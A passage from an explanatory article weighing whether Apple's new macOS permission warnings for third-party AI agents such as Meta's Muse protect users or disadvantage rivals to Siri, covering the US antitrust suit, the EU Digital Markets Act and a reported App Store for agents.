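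The change would also affect some rivals more than others. Muse can book a restaurant from Meta's cloud without controlling a Mac, but an agent whose main purpose is to operate Mac apps depends far more on the permission. The change may also help the current leaders against later entrants, because permissions already granted remain in effect. People who had already set up Muse or ChatGPT can keep using them as before, while a new competitor has to take every customer through the warnings.

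### What the timing shows

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May to August | Apple advertises several jobs related to agents |
| September | Meta launches Muse |
| 2 October | Apple announces that it will tighten Full Disk Access |
| 3 November | Apple lets developers test Siri AI with any action their apps declare |
| 8 November | Bloomberg reports that Apple may turn Siri into an agent |
| 16 November | Apple releases the beta with the new warnings |
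| 19 November | Bloomberg reports on the job listing for a senior engineering manager |

Apple announced the restrictions about five weeks before Bloomberg reported Apple's plans for an agent. That timing doesn't rule out favouritism, because Apple knew its own plans before reporters did. Its hiring shows that it was working on agents by May.

The hiring doesn't prove the accusation either. Muse created a privacy problem and a competitive threat at the same time, so the order of events fits about equally well whether Apple acted in October to protect users or to slow Meta down.

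The critics have a better argument in that Apple is using a single update, macOS 27.3, both to add warnings for outside agents and to give Siri AI many more ways to act in apps. Delay could also help Apple before its own agent is ready. If people become attached to the first agent they use, as Gurman argues, Apple gains from anything that keeps them undecided until the end of 2027. But Apple would need to know that the warnings put people off for long enough to matter, and it softened the process in the next beta.

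### The Justice Department's lawsuit

The US Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, accusing it of having a "smartphone monopoly" (Miller, 2025, *Apple slams DOJ lawsuit*). The department and a group of states filed the complaint in federal court in New Jersey. It relies mainly on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unfairly excluding competitors, but not to be large or successful.

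The complaint's five main examples all concern the iPhone: super apps, cloud gaming, messaging, smartwatches and digital wallets. A super app combines many services in one program and works in much the same way on any phone, so its users have less reason to stay with Apple. A capable agent could have the same effect, so limits on agents would fit the department's theory if Apple imposed them on the iPhone. The department also anticipates Apple's defence, calling Apple's privacy and security arguments an "elastic shield" that the company stretches or contracts to suit its business.

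Apple denies the allegations. In June 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, which meant that the allegations could amount to a violation if the department proved them. Apple filed its formal answer in July. Bloomberg mentioned the lawsuit in its article of 19 November 2026 but reported no verdict or settlement.

The case would be hard to extend to the Mac. The department defines its markets as smartphones and a narrower group of more expensive ones. Macs are only about a tenth of personal computers sold worldwide, and a court would ask why someone who disliked Apple's rules for agents couldn't buy a Windows computer instead. US courts rarely accept that one company's products form a market of their own.

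Congress could set a different test. *Bipartisan lawmakers reintroduce bill to limit Big Tech gatekeeping, Apple shoots back* (Mendes, 2026) reports that lawmakers reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June, and that Apple strongly opposes it. An earlier version would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products in ways that materially harmed competition, and it counted operating systems and digital assistants as possible platforms. It also allowed a defence for measures that protect privacy or security, if no less discriminatory measure would work. If Congress passed such a rule, Apple would have to explain why it couldn't offer careful agent makers an entitlement.

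### The EU's Digital Markets Act

European law addresses the critics' complaint more directly. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can name a large company a "gatekeeper" for particular services, and the company must then follow the Act's rules for those services. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the same operating system features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may still protect the integrity of its system, but only with strictly necessary and proportionate measures, which it must justify.

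This would be a demanding test for the new warnings, because Apple would have to show that five confirmations are necessary for Muse and explain why Siri needs none.

The European Commission named Apple a gatekeeper for iOS, the App Store and Safari in September 2023, and added iPadOS in April 2024. Neither decision covers macOS, so neither requires Apple to treat agents equally on the Mac.

The Commission could still bring macOS under the act, as it did with the iPad's operating system. The act presumes that a service is important enough to be covered if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The iPad's operating system had too few ordinary users, but the Commission investigated and decided that businesses depended on it. It would have to make a similar case for macOS.

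The duty already applies to the iPhone. If Apple's agent could operate other companies' iPhone apps, Meta or OpenAI could ask for the same ability in Europe. The Commission has shown interest in this kind of access, opening proceedings in January 2026 on how Google should let rival AI services use the Android features available to Gemini.

Rivals might wait a long time for results. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open some iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. *Meta challenges Apple's plan for EU-mandated third-party device interoperability* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Meta and Apple were still arguing in July 2026 about how device pairing should work. Apple can also leave a feature out of its European products. In 2024 it blamed the act for its decision to leave out iPhone Mirroring, which shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac.

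### The reported App Store for agents

On 6 December, Bloomberg reported that Apple had discussed an App Store for AI agents. In one version of the idea, downloading an iPhone app would also install an agent from the same developer, much as some apps now include an iMessage extension, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple weighs App Store for AI agents to protect core business* (2026).

The discussions about an App Store for iPhone AI agents are separate from the work on Apple's own agent. Quintet (2026), in *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents*, notes that Apple hasn't announced the store or given a date, and that the report leaves open what an app's agent could do, what data it would need and whether it would work with Siri.

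In May, The Information reported that Apple was already planning how to allow agents into the existing App Store while preventing them from deleting people's content or causing similar problems, according to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026).

Apple has a financial reason to keep agents tied to apps. Gurman estimates that the App Store brings in more than $20 billion a year and that Google pays Apple roughly the same amount to be the default search engine. Both sums could shrink if people asked an agent to do things instead of opening apps or searching the web. Protecting that income is a stronger commercial motive than protecting Siri, which Apple doesn't sell.

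A store would let Apple decide which agents to approve, which parts of the iPhone they could use, how prominently to show them and what share of their sales to take. Apple's reviews could also delay updates. If a review took ten days, an agent that changes every few days would always be behind its own web version.

The reported design could limit rivals even if Apple approved every agent. An airline's agent could change a flight in the airline's app and a hotel's agent could move a booking, but doing both would require an agent that worked across apps. If outside agents had to stay within their own apps, Siri would be the natural choice to coordinate them, and Muse would lose much of its purpose on the iPhone. This limit would matter most to competitors, though the summaries of Bloomberg's report do not mention any plan by Apple to impose it.

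Fees are uncertain too. Apple has reportedly told some partners that it won't take a commission on Siri integrations at first but might charge later, according to KNTS's *Apple is working on App Store rules for AI agents*. Apple could do the same with an agent store, introducing fees once developers depend on it.

Apple would have less power over agents on the Mac, because people can install software from a developer's website. In the EU, the App Store has gatekeeper status, so Apple must offer developers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions, which would probably apply to agents that come with apps.

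The newsletter also partly supports Apple's side. MacDailyNews reports that Federighi has resisted rebuilding iOS around agents, partly because of the company's long-standing privacy and security priorities. If that is accurate, Apple's caution has held back its own plans as well as other companies'. The account comes from unnamed sources and also attributes the resistance to executives having little incentive to replace systems they spent decades building.

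### Facts that would separate the explanations

Apple could be trying to protect people and also be pleased that its rivals suffer. Its actions when its own agent arrives will be better evidence of its motives than its statements now.

| What to look for | Would support Apple's explanation | Would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Setup of Apple's agent | Users choose its folders and apps, and see equivalent warnings about mistakes | It has full access from the start, with no equivalent warning |
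| Simpler setup for rivals | Any agent can qualify by meeting a published security standard | Only Apple's agent or chosen partners can have it |
| Technical access | Rivals can use the same interfaces for operating apps | Apple keeps the most reliable interfaces for itself |
| Rules of an agent store | Outside agents can work across apps with permission | Only Siri can work across apps |

How Apple sets up its own agent is the most important of these. The prompts wouldn't have to be identical, since Apple's customers already know the company. But a user should be able to keep Apple's agent out of Mail, make it ask before acting and see when it is controlling another app, because it could make the same mistakes as Muse.

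Giving rivals equal access would take more work. Apple could grant an entitlement to any agent that runs its code in a sandbox, keeps a record of its actions and passes independent tests for prompt injection. Holding its own agent to the same standard would answer most of the critics' objections. If Apple launched its agent and then refused to publish a standard, it would be much harder to justify the difference in access as a security measure.

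Rivals may get some of the same tools as Apple's agent. One early sign is that the group behind Apple's August advertisement for computer-use APIs also serves outside developers.

Siri AI is due to start acting in other companies' apps for the general public in the spring. Mac users will then be able to check whether the blue indicator appears when Siri is in control, which will be a smaller version of the main test.
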